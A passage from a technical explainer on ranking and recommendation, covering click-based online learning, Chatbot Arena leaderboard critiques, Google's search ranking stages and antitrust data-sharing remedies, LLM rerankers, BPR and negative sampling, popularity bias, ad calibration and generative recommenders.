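In the running example, A, B and C score 1, 2 and 0, so the system shows B, A, C with probability 0.486 and A, B, C with probability 0.216. If a user sees B, A, C and clicks only A, the preference for A over B gets a weight of 0.307. If a user sees A, B, C and clicks only B, the preference for B over A gets a weight of 0.693. Multiplying each weight by the probability of its list gives 0.149 in both cases, so the ranker's current order doesn't give either document an advantage.

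Exploration also has a drawback here, since more than half of users would see an order other than the ranker's best guess. That share falls as the ranker's scores move further apart. If they were twice as far apart, B, A, C would appear 76% of the time. In simulations, Oosterhuis and de Rijke found that this method learned faster than dueling bandit gradient descent and produced better final rankings, even when clicks were nearly random.

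Learning from logs avoids experimenting on every search, and engineers can test a ranker before any user sees it. But methods such as inverse propensity scoring depend on good estimates of examination probabilities. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared learning from logs with online learning in simulations. When clicks had little bias or noise, learning from logs could produce the best rankings. With more bias or noise, it could make results worse for users, while online learning was more robust. However, online learning requires control over what users see, and its mistakes reach them immediately. For most companies, it is probably safer to train on logs that include some randomised results and then compare the new ranker with the old one by interleaving.

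### Public voting on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a public site that started in 2023 and is also known as LMArena, applies head-to-head testing to language models. A user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes because raw win rates would favor models that faced weaker opponents. It reports the scores on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

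In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these votes and 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest score favours lucky results. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

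The organisers replied that they publish a score only for the model the company releases. The Decoder reports that they also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage. The luck would disappear if the published score used only votes cast after the company had chosen a version. But the company would still have picked the version Arena's voters liked best, which a rival with only one attempt can't do. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the reply didn't address this incentive to game the rankings. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

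Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data helps on Arena's kind of prompts, but not that any company used it this way. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. According to 404 Media, it accepted some criticisms and planned changes, but said some of the numbers were wrong. Most of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

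Removing models can also make the scores less reliable. Singh and colleagues found that the site had, without announcement, stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Comparing a retired model with one it was never matched against assumes that models' relative strengths stay constant. If users later ask harder questions, a retired model's score still reflects the easier ones.

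Another criticism is that voters reward style over accuracy. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human-labelled data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It claims that a wrong answer with bold text, emojis and a confident tone can beat a correct one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the broader claim that such leaderboards measure how persuasive responses are to typical users on typical queries. The evidence from Singh and colleagues doesn't establish this, because they studied how the site selected and displayed models, not why people voted as they did.

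The organisers had already introduced a correction called style control in 2024. It adds differences in features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\bigl(s_i-s_j+\beta(x_i-x_j)\bigr),$$

where $x$ measures a feature of each response and $\beta$ is its estimated effect on votes. If the style term is 0.25, the longer of two equally good responses wins 56% of the time. Without the correction, a model that always had this advantage would gain 43 points. However, the estimate comes from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that changes only the style. If better models also tend to write longer answers, the correction may remove some of the credit they deserve.

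## Building a search ranker

A search engine can't run its best model on every page in its index. Suppose a large neural network takes 5 milliseconds to score a document. Scoring 20 documents takes a tenth of a second, but scoring 20,000 takes 100 seconds. Search engines therefore rank in stages. Fast models remove most of the candidates, and slower ones order the few that remain.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) described these stages in its August liability opinion in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that revealed much about how Google's search works. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages. A retrieval system narrows these to tens of thousands, a first ranking step picks several hundred for detailed scoring, and about ten reach the user. Smaller search engines use the same stages with smaller numbers.

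| Stage | Documents kept | Typical model | Training data | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Thousands | Word matching and embeddings | Clicked or relevant pages, with sampled pages as losers | Softmax |
| Score | Hundreds | Boosted trees or a small neural network | Grades and clicks | NDCG-weighted pairs or softmax |
| Rerank | Tens | A transformer that reads query and page together | Grades, or labels from a larger model | RankNet or softmax |

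An embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers $q$ and each page into a list $d$, and scores the page by the dot product $q\cdot d$. The engine computes the lists for all pages in advance, so at search time it only has to compute the query's list and find the pages with the highest scores. Training uses the softmax loss, with a relevant page as the target and a sample of other pages as the losers.

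The choice of losing pages matters a lot in retrieval, which has to reject almost the entire web. Training on first-page results alone may not teach a model to do this, as the Baidu test suggested. *Pairwise Judgment Formulation for Semantic Embedding Model in Web Search* (2024) compared ways of turning query logs into training pairs for embedding models. A hybrid rule that places a clicked result above any unclicked one worked better than simpler rules, such as placing it above only the skipped results, even though that rule is standard for rankers.

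Later stages can't recover a page that an earlier one dropped. If retrieval finds 90% of the relevant pages and the scoring stage keeps 95% of those, even a perfect reranker can show at most 85.5% of them. Engineers therefore judge the early stages by recall (the share of relevant pages kept) and the final order by NDCG.

The last stage changed most with BERT, which Google released in 2018. Unlike an embedding model, which has to summarise a page before the query arrives, a cross-encoder reads the query and the page together. It can therefore check whether a page about iron-rich foods actually lists any, but it can't do this work in advance. Lin, Nogueira and Yates surveyed these methods in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) and judged that pretrained transformers had revolutionised the field.

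### How Google uses clicks and ratings

The September remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) gives the most detailed public account of Google's training data. Most of the technical detail comes from sworn testimony by Google's engineers and an expert witness for the company, so it is strong evidence of what Google's systems use.

Navboost is the simplest of these systems. An engineer called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table" of queries, web results and clicks. Google builds it from 13 months of data from users worldwide. Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much, roughly 16 times as long.

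Glue extends the table to everything else on the results page, such as maps, images and information panels. Its log has four kinds of information:

- the query, with its language and the user's location and device
- the ten web links and the other features on the page, with their ranking
- clicks, hovers and time spent on the page
- spelling corrections and other interpretations of the query

A table of past clicks is most useful for common queries. If 50,000 people have searched for a phrase, the table shows which pages they clicked, but it has no entry for a phrase nobody has searched for. RankEmbed, a neural network that matches queries and pages by meaning, helps with rare or "long-tail" queries. It can find a good page even if the page lacks some of the query's words.

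Google trains RankEmbed on both kinds of feedback, using a sample of 70 days of search logs and scores that human raters gave to results. Google also uses the raters' scores to measure the quality of its results. The court redacted the size of the sample, and its description doesn't include the loss function or the relative weight of clicks and ratings.

A common way to combine clicks with relevance grades is to give the ranker click statistics as features and train it to predict the grades. If the number of views is also a feature, the ranker can learn when a click rate is reliable. It can then apply what it learns from a few thousand grades to billions of clicks.

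RankEmbed gave better results than Google's earlier ranking models even though Google trained it on a hundredth of the data, which suggests that a better model can make up for having far fewer clicks. But even this small sample came from a log far larger than any rival's, and a larger log is more likely to contain a rare query. The court concluded that RankEmbed's data had contributed directly to Google's lead in quality.

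### What Google must share

A U.S. federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. These deals also gave Google clicks that rivals might otherwise have received. In its final judgment of 5 December 2025, the court therefore ordered Google to share some of this data with approved competitors at marginal cost (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

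| Google must share | Google may keep |
|---|---|
| User data behind Glue, including Navboost's clicks | The Glue and Navboost models |
| User data behind RankEmbed | RankEmbed itself and the human raters' scores |
| A list of the pages in its index, with duplicates marked | The contents of the pages it crawled |
| When it first saw and last crawled each page | Algorithms and ranking signals |
| Each page's spam score and device type | The Knowledge Graph, advertising data and training data for its Gemini models |

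Google has to provide the user data at least twice, and the court will set the exact number. The order covers only data from users in the United States. A rival gets the index data once and still has to crawl the pages itself.

The Glue data is probably the most useful part for training a ranker, because it records what appeared on the page as well as what users clicked. A rival needs the results' positions to correct for position bias. The rival would still have to collect its own grades, both to train on and to check whether the corrections worked.

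Google objected that a rival could train a language model to copy its rankings by using the displayed order as the target. Judge Amit Mehta (2025) replied in *United States v. Google LLC* that raw user data did not carry the same risk of cloning as the disclosures at issue in an earlier case against Microsoft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) cites a Google executive's testimony that a model trained on all of Google's logs and ranking information would not equal Google Search, but would still be "a very useful technical component" for building a new search engine. A model that imitates the order of results could be useful and still fall short of Google Search because it has no index and no fresh clicks.

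The court treated finished rankings more strictly than click data. Google must also license its search results to approved competitors for five years, initially for up to 40% of their annual US queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) agrees with Google that competitors should not use these results to train language models. Competitors may use the shared click data to improve their algorithms, but may not resell it without permission.

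Privacy rules may decide how useful the click data is. Rivals need the most help with rare queries, but these are also the most likely to identify a person. The founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo testified that Google had removed 99% of the queries from a similar data set in Europe, which made it "kind of useless". He runs a competitor, but the problem is real, because a filter that keeps only queries typed by many people removes the rare ones.

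The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to provide any data, because the licence terms and privacy safeguards were unfinished. The judge was still concerned about delays at the end of October, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

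Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling, arguing that it won users by offering a better product. It also wants the court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data sharing. The government has asked the court to consider banning Google's payments for default placement (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Both sides requested oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

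### Language models as rerankers

A large language model can rerank results without any training on clicks or grades. A pointwise prompt contains one document and the question of whether it answers the query. The system then sorts the documents by the probability of "yes". A pairwise prompt contains two documents, and the model picks the better one. A listwise prompt contains a numbered group of documents, and the model lists the numbers in order of relevance.

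Sun, Yan and colleagues introduced RankGPT, the best-known listwise method, in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). A hundred documents were too many for one prompt, so RankGPT used a sliding window of 20. The model first orders the documents at positions 81 to 100, then those at 71 to 90, and so on until it reaches positions 1 to 20. Each window overlaps the next by ten, so a good document can move from the bottom to the top in nine calls. If the model never made mistakes, a single pass would find the ten best documents.

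Qin, Jagerman and colleagues at Google argued in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) that ordering a long list is too hard for most models, but choosing between two documents is easy. They used Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The table gives NDCG@10 on two TREC collections, where every method reranked the top 100 BM25 results.

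| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| monoT5, trained on MS MARCO labels | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Listwise, GPT-3.5 | 0.658 | 0.629 |
| Listwise, GPT-4 | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| Pairwise, Flan-UL2 | 0.724 | 0.707 |

The collections have only 43 and 54 graded queries, so the difference between GPT-4 and Flan-UL2 on the 2020 collection is not meaningful. The results show more clearly that a much smaller model could compete with GPT-4 when given an easier question. GPT-4 may also have seen these public collections during training. Sun and colleagues therefore tested it on 21 new questions about recent events, and it still produced the best rankings.

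However, pairwise prompting takes 9,900 calls to compare every pair of 100 documents in both orders. Qin and colleagues also tried ten passes of a bubble sort, each of which moves the best remaining document to the top. This takes 1,890 calls and gave rankings of nearly the same quality.

The next table estimates the cost of reranking 100 passages of 100 tokens each. It assumes another 100 tokens per call for the query and instructions, and illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

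| Method | Calls | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 100 | 2 cents |
| Listwise, sliding window | 9 | 2 cents |
| Pairwise, ten passes | 1,890 | 58 cents |
| Pairwise, every pair | 9,900 | $3.02 |
| Listwise, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call | 9 | 7 cents |
| Pointwise, with 300 tokens of reasoning per call | 100 | 17 cents |

Even at about 2 cents per query, the listwise method would cost a search engine with 10 million queries a day about $225,000 a day. It also adds delay because its nine windows have to run one after another, whereas the 100 pointwise calls can run at the same time.

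### Reasoning before ranking

Since 2025, researchers have trained rerankers that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers often test these rerankers on BRIGHT, a benchmark that Su, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for queries where matching words or topics is not enough. For instance, a programmer may describe a bug, and the relevant page may explain the underlying rule without mentioning anything in the description. An embedding model that scored 0.590 on a standard retrieval benchmark scored 0.183 on BRIGHT.

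Weller and colleagues trained Rank1 (2025) on more than 600,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model. Rank1 reasons about one document at a time. ReasonRank, which Wenhan Liu and colleagues published in August 2025, is faster because it reasons once for a whole group of documents. It learns first from R1's examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewards good rankings. It reached 0.406 on BRIGHT, but as part of a full search pipeline, so better retrieval may explain some of the improvement over the embedding model.

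Reasoning does not always improve reranking. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025), Jedidi and colleagues trained pointwise rerankers with and without reasoning on the same data, and those without it generally ranked better. Switching off reasoning in a model trained to use it also improved its rankings. They found that reasoning pushed the model towards a firm yes or no, so it lost the intermediate scores that separate a partly relevant document from a useless one. This problem applies less to listwise rerankers, which have to order the documents whatever they conclude about each.

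A sensible approach is to use a reasoning reranker only for difficult queries and only on the top 10 or 20 candidates. A thousand tokens of reasoning won't improve the results for an easy query, such as a search for a company's homepage.

### Sensitivity to input order

A language model's ranking can change when the same documents appear in a different order. Qin and colleagues reversed BM25's list before giving it to GPT-3.5 for listwise ranking, and NDCG on TREC 2019 fell from 0.658 to about 0.33. When Flan-UL2 compared every pair of documents instead, reversing the list barely changed its score.

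Small errors compound as the window slides. A document that starts at position 95 has to finish in the top half of eight windows to reach the last one. If the model places it correctly 90% of the time in each window, it gets there with probability $0.9^8=0.43$. A document that starts at position 5 appears only in the last window, so it can't drop out earlier. The method therefore works best when the previous stage has already put most good documents near the top.

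For pairwise prompts, the usual remedy is to ask twice with the documents swapped. If the model picks whichever document comes first both times, the answers conflict and the system counts a tie. For lists, Tang and colleagues proposed permutation self-consistency in 2023. The system shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and finds the order that best agrees with all the rankings. This raised GPT-3.5's scores by up to 7–18%, depending on the task, but ranking 20 shuffles takes 20 times as much computation as ranking one.

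Training can remove some of the sensitivity to input order without adding computation per query. RankVicuna and RankZephyr, two open listwise rerankers, were trained on shuffled input lists so that they could not rely on the original order. Pointwise scoring avoids the problem completely because the model scores each document separately.

### Distilling a large model into a small ranker

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) ranks the candidates for a sample of queries, and a small ranker (the student) learns to reproduce that order. The live system runs only the student, which takes less compute.

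Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT order 20 passages for each of 10,000 MS MARCO queries. Each ordering gives 190 pairs, which they used to train a student model with 440 million parameters, using RankNet's loss. At the prices assumed above, ChatGPT's orderings would cost about $25 in total, compared with $225,000 a day for running the same kind of model on live traffic. On BEIR, a group of varied search tasks, the student beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on human labels.

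An order doesn't show how close the documents' scores were. If the teacher scores A, B and C at 5.0, 4.9 and 0, the order alone doesn't show that A and B are almost tied. When the teacher provides scores, the student can learn from them using value difference regression, with the scores in place of ratings, or ListNet's loss, with the scores in place of grades. If the teacher returns only an order, RankNet or ListMLE is the natural choice.

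Companies use language models in a similar way to fill gaps in their click data. At eBay, *LLMDistill4Ads* (2025) uses cross-encoders to pass a language model's judgements to a system that suggests search phrases for advertisers. A lack of clicks does not reliably show that a phrase is irrelevant.

Apple added relevance labels from a language model to the behavioural data used to train its App Store ranker. *Scaling Search Relevance* reports that this raised the conversion rate by 0.24% in a worldwide A/B test, a small but statistically significant gain. The largest improvements were for rare queries, which had too little behavioural data to learn from. Because the test measured user behaviour, the gain can't simply reflect the ranker agreeing with the language model that labelled its training data.

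## Building a recommender from implicit feedback

A recommender often has no query, so it has to predict what a person wants from what that person and others have done before. Its log contains films watched, songs played and products bought, but no rejections. A viewer who hasn't watched a film may dislike it or may never have come across it. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) describes the gaps in such a log as a mixture of real negative feedback and missing values. Some services also record what they displayed, which lets them treat skipped items as losers, as in search. But even a busy user sees only a tiny part of a large catalogue, so most of the gaps stay ambiguous.

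Rendle and colleagues object to the obvious approach, which is to label every item the user took 1 and everything else 0, then train a model to predict the labels. They note that the items labelled 0 include everything the system might recommend later, so a model flexible enough to fit the labels exactly would score all of these items 0 and could not rank them. The approach works only because limits on the model's flexibility prevent an exact fit.

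### Bayesian personalised ranking

Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) turns the log into comparisons by assuming that a user prefers each item she took to each item she didn't. It assumes nothing about her preference between two items she took, or between two she didn't. The system needs to rank the items she didn't take, so it has to infer their order from what similar users did.

Let $x_{ui}$ be the score of item $i$ for user $u$. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that $u$ prefers $i$ to $j$ is the logistic function $\sigma(x_{ui}-x_{uj})$. The "Bayesian" part is a prior, the assumption that the model's parameters $\Theta$ are normally distributed around zero. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable parameters maximise the probability of all the comparisons multiplied by the prior. Taking logarithms gives

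$$\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(x_{ui}-x_{uj})-\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

where $i$ is an item that $u$ took, $j$ is one she didn't, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior keeps the parameters small. The first term is RankNet's logistic pairwise loss with the sign reversed. The difference from RankNet is that nobody judged the losing items. The algorithm picks them at random, which is called negative sampling.

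BPR works with any scoring model, but the usual choice is matrix factorisation. Each user has a short list of numbers $w_u$, each item has a list $h_i$ of the same length, and the score is their dot product $w_u\cdot h_i$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random user $u$ and an item $i$ that she took.
2. Draw a random item $j$ that she didn't take.
3. Compute $e=1-\sigma(x_{ui}-x_{uj})$, the probability the model gives to the wrong order.
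4. With step size $\alpha$, update the three lists, using their old values on the right:

$$\begin{aligned}w_u&\leftarrow w_u+\alpha\,[\,e\,(h_i-h_j)-\lambda w_u],\\ h_i&\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,[\,e\,w_u-\lambda h_i],\\ h_j&\leftarrow h_j+\alpha\,[-e\,w_u-\lambda h_j].\end{aligned}$$

(The $\lambda$ absorbs the constant 2 from differentiating the square.) The objective implies subtracting the $\lambda$ term, but the update printed in the original BPR paper adds it, which would make the parameters grow.

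Suppose a user has the list (1.0, 0.5), a film she watched has (0.4, 0.6), and one she didn't watch has (0.8, 0.2). The films score 0.7 and 0.9, so the order is wrong and $e$ is 0.55. With a step size of 0.1 and no $\lambda$ term, one update changes the scores to 0.77 and 0.82, which reduces the gap from 0.2 to about 0.05.

Drawing examples at random avoids two problems. A million users with 50 items each, in a catalogue of 100,000, produce about 5 trillion pairs, too many to process even once. Going through the log user by user also compares the same taken item with many items the user didn't take, one after another, which Rendle and colleagues found much slower. In their experiments, BPR ranked items better than the best possible single list shown to every user.

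### Easy and hard losers

The model soon learns to rank a random loser below the winner, and further updates on such pairs have little effect. The push $e$ is 0.5 when the two items have equal scores, 0.119 when the winner leads by 2, and 0.018 when it leads by 4, so an update at a lead of 4 changes the model about 28 times less than one at equal scores. For someone who watches only horror films, sampling a random children's cartoon as the loser changes almost nothing after the first few passes. If 100 of 100,000 items are close competitors, uniform sampling draws one of them about once in 1,000 updates.

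Hard negative sampling picks losers that the model currently scores highly, for example by drawing ten untaken items and using the highest-scoring one. But high-scoring untaken items are also what the system should recommend, so hard sampling can train the model to rank good recommendations lower, and it does so more often as the model improves. Suppose the user would like 0.5% of the untaken items, and the model already scores these above the rest. A random draw picks one of them 0.5% of the time, the highest-scoring of ten draws is one of them 4.9% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is one of them 39% of the time.

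In *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) tried to find losers that the user had probably seen. They grouped users whose lists of numbers were similar, then sampled items that were popular in the user's group but that she hadn't taken. The table gives the NDCG of this and other samplers under the BPR loss, using matrix factorisation and LightGCN, a neural network that passes information between users and the items they took.

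| Source of losers | Matrix factorisation, MovieLens-100K | Matrix factorisation, Yelp | LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | LightGCN, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.264 | 0.056 | 0.281 | 0.062 |
| Popular overall | 0.254 | 0.056 | 0.275 | 0.060 |
| Hardest of ten | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Popular with similar users | 0.257 | 0.068 | 0.332 | 0.076 |

With matrix factorisation, hard losers helped on Yelp, which has nearly 20,000 businesses, but hurt on MovieLens-100K, which has about 1,000 films. This fits the argument above, since a small catalogue in which people have rated many films probably has a larger share of items that a given user would like. Sampling losers by overall popularity had little effect, but the version tested favoured popular items only slightly, so that an item chosen by 1,000 times as many users was only twice as likely to be the loser.

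The group method did best with LightGCN. A weak point in its reasoning is that an item's popularity among similar users, which suggests that this user has seen the item, is also the standard reason to recommend it to her. These public data sets don't record what users saw, so the experiment can't show how many of the items sampled as losers were real rejections.

### How much the implementation matters

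Many papers use BPR as a baseline, and many of them probably understate its performance. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) tuned the versions of BPR in several open-source libraries and compared them with their own. The table gives NDCG for the top 100 positions on films and songs. Mult-VAE is a neural network, and EASE is a simple linear model of which items go together.

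| Model | MovieLens-20M | Million Song Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.191 | 0.058 |
| BPR in RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 |
| BPR in LightFM | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| BPR in Implicit | 0.288 | 0.257 |
| BPR in Cornac | 0.369 | 0.311 |
| BPR, the researchers' version | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| EASE | 0.422 | 0.391 |

Two of the libraries did no better than recommending the same popular items to everyone. A new method could more than double their scores on film data and still score below a well-implemented BPR.

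Milogradskii and colleagues then varied one part of their own version at a time. Using separate $\lambda$ values for users, winners and losers instead of a single shared value raised NDCG by 6% on films but lowered it by 10% on songs. Replacing plain gradient descent with RMSProp, which rescales each step, reduced NDCG from 0.388 to 0.221 on films and from 0.313 to 0.063 on songs. Adaptive sampling, which favours hard losers, raised NDCG by 3% on films and 5% on songs, and cut the number of training passes on films from about 350 to 85.

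The researchers blame the poor results of RecBole and LightFM on their optimisers, Adam and Adagrad. That explanation seems incomplete, because the researchers' own version scored 0.382 on films with Adam, within 2% of its score with plain gradient descent.

Which model did best also depended on how they split the data. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, which is closer to real use, their BPR matched the best competing models on film data and beat EASE by 15% on Yelp. A reported gain of a few per cent over BPR therefore means little unless the paper tuned BPR as thoroughly as the new model and split the data by time.

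### Sampled softmax and later losses

BPR uses one loser per update. Sampled softmax compares the taken item with several random losers at once:

$$L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j}e^{x_{uj}-x_{ui}}\Bigr).$$

With a single loser, this is the BPR loss. With several, the highest-scoring losers in the sample are automatically pushed down the most. If the taken item scores 2 and three losers score 2, 0 and −2, the pushes on the losers are 0.464, 0.063 and 0.009.

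*SimCE* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared BPR with sampled softmax on 12 data sets. With matrix factorisation, sampled softmax raised NDCG at ten positions by 18% on shopping data from Alibaba, but by only 2% on Pinterest and 3% on Gowalla, a location-sharing site. The paper also proposed a loss that keeps only the highest-scoring loser in each sample and applies a hinge loss with a margin. It beat BPR and sampled softmax in 93 of 96 comparisons. On Alibaba, its gain over sampled softmax was 69% with matrix factorisation but 18% with LightGCN, so a weak baseline may explain much of the larger gain.

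Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *PSL*, for giving hard losers less weight. Softmax weights grow exponentially with the loser's score, so a few losers that the user would have liked can dominate training. In practice, developers divide the scores by a small "temperature", which makes the weights more extreme. At a temperature of 0.2, a loser that scores 0.5 higher than another gets 12 times the weight. Replacing the exponential function with a straight line that stops at zero reduces this to 5 times. The paper reports better accuracy and more resistance to false negatives on four data sets.

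Both changes could help, because the right emphasis on hard losers depends on how many of them are mistakes, meaning items the user would have liked. The hardest item in the whole catalogue is often a mistake, while the hardest in a small random sample from a huge catalogue rarely is.

A third line of work avoids sampling. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) approximates softmax with a weighted squared loss over every item. The squared loss allows a faster training method, which solves exactly for the user lists while holding the item lists fixed, then does the reverse. They report rankings at least as good as softmax's, with much faster training. So a pointwise loss over all the gaps, the approach that BPR was designed to replace, can work well with the right weights.

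### Popularity bias

A recommender has popularity bias when it favours popular items more than its users' tastes justify. One cause is selection bias, since a system that keeps recommending popular items makes them even more popular. Position bias adds to this when the popular items also appear at the top of the list.

BPR itself contributes to the problem. In the earlier example, with a catalogue of 100,000 items, users took items 50 million times, and each taken item is paired with one random loser. Every item therefore loses about 500 times per pass. An item taken by 10,000 users wins 10,000 times, while one taken by 10 users wins only 10 times. Training raises the first item's score and lowers the second's for nearly every user.

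*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how popularity affects the list of numbers that represents each item. Each user who takes an item pulls its list towards her own. A popular item has many different takers, so their combined pull is roughly towards the average user, and popular items all move in the same direction. In LightGCN trained on a MovieLens data set, an item's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity.

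The simplest correction is to draw losers in proportion to their popularity, so that an item loses about as often as it wins. This removes almost all the effect of popularity from the scores, which is usually too much, because popularity is also evidence of quality. In the replicability study, showing everyone the most popular films achieved nearly half the NDCG of the best BPR model. Many large systems sample by popularity unintentionally because, to save time, they use other users' chosen items in the same training batch as losers. In 2019, Yi and colleagues at Google proposed correcting for this by subtracting the logarithm of each item's sampling frequency from its score during training. The choice of losers should also match the task. *Personalized Ranking for Non-Uniformly Sampled Items* (Gantner, Drumond and colleagues, 2012) adapted BPR to a contest whose test losers were not sampled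 uniformly.

Other corrections give less weight to interactions with popular items, penalise scores that follow popularity, or rearrange the finished list. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, instead edits a trained model without retraining it. The method estimates a popularity direction for each user and item and subtracts the part of its vector that lies along that direction. Islam reports that this improved recommendations of both popular and niche items on three data sets. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the model with separate updates for personal taste and for popularity. Training loss fell to under 5% of the usual level, which they present as strong evidence that the model represents taste better. Their accuracy on held-out data is better evidence, because a low training loss can also come from overfitting.

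Ordinary held-out clicks are a poor test of these methods. They come from a system that favoured popular items, so a model with the same bias will predict them well. Islam used test data free of this bias, which a service can collect by showing some items at random.

### Click probabilities for advertising

An advertising system needs click probabilities as well as an order, because it typically ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $6 per click for an ad with a click probability of 1%, and another bids $1.50 for an ad with a probability of 5%. The expected payments are 6 cents and 7.5 cents, so the second ad should win. Adding 3 to both scores before converting them to probabilities leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, but it raises the probabilities to 17% and 51%. The expected payments become $1.01 and $0.77, so the first ad wrongly wins.

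A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 2% of the ads it rates at 2% get a click. The pointwise log loss encourages this, but when clicks are rare, it gives weak guidance on order. If the model predicts 1% for an ad that nobody clicked, the log loss pushes its score down by only 0.01. In a pair with a clicked ad of equal score, the push is 0.5. Advertising systems therefore often minimise a weighted sum:

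$$L=(1-a)\,L_{\text{pointwise}}+a\,L_{\text{pairwise}}.$$

Li and colleagues described such a combination for ads in Twitter's timeline in 2015.

The two parts need not conflict. If clicks on the ads in a list are independent, the log-odds of a click minimise both the log loss and the logistic pairwise loss between clicked and unclicked ads. Softmax does conflict with the log loss, because its best scores are the logarithms of the click probabilities. For probabilities of 50% and 10%, the best gap between the scores is 2.20 under the log loss and 1.61 under softmax, so minimising their sum gives a gap in between. For 5% and 1%, the gaps are 1.65 and 1.61, so the conflict nearly disappears when clicks are rare. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Google proposed a listwise loss with the same best scores as the log loss.

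Sampling can also spoil calibration. If engineers keep all the clicks but only a tenth of the non-clicks, the model will predict 9.2% for an ad whose true rate is 1%. Subtracting log 10 from the score corrects this. After any such change, engineers should compare predicted and actual click rates separately for each type of ad, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

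### Generative recommenders

Some recent recommenders generate a list instead of scoring items one by one. *OneRec* (Deng et al., 2025), from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, represents each video as a short code. Given a user's history, the model generates the codes of the next videos to show, much as a language model generates words.

OneRec further trains its recommender with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a generative model using pairs of better and worse outputs. A language model can produce two answers to the same prompt for a person to compare, but a recommender normally shows one list per visit, so the data don't show how the user would have reacted to another. OneRec therefore generates many lists for the same user and scores them with a separate model trained on past behaviour. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring lists form the training pair.

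In a live test against Kuaishou's existing multi-stage system, OneRec raised total watch time by 1.21% without this step and by 1.68% with it. A technical report later in 2025 described a version that used reinforcement learning instead of direct preference optimisation, and reported that time spent rose by 0.54% in Kuaishou's main app and by 1.24% in its lighter version. These are the company's own results. The scoring model learned from behaviour and the tests measured behaviour, so the results show that people watched more, but not whether they would have chosen to on reflection.

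### Does engagement reveal preference?

Services treat engagement as a sign of preference partly because it is easy to measure, as Ziv Epstein, first author of a 2026 study on the subject, told Stanford (2026). But people also stop to look at things that annoy them and reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well engagement matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted actions such as replies, retweets and lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, through their browsers, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random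 order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

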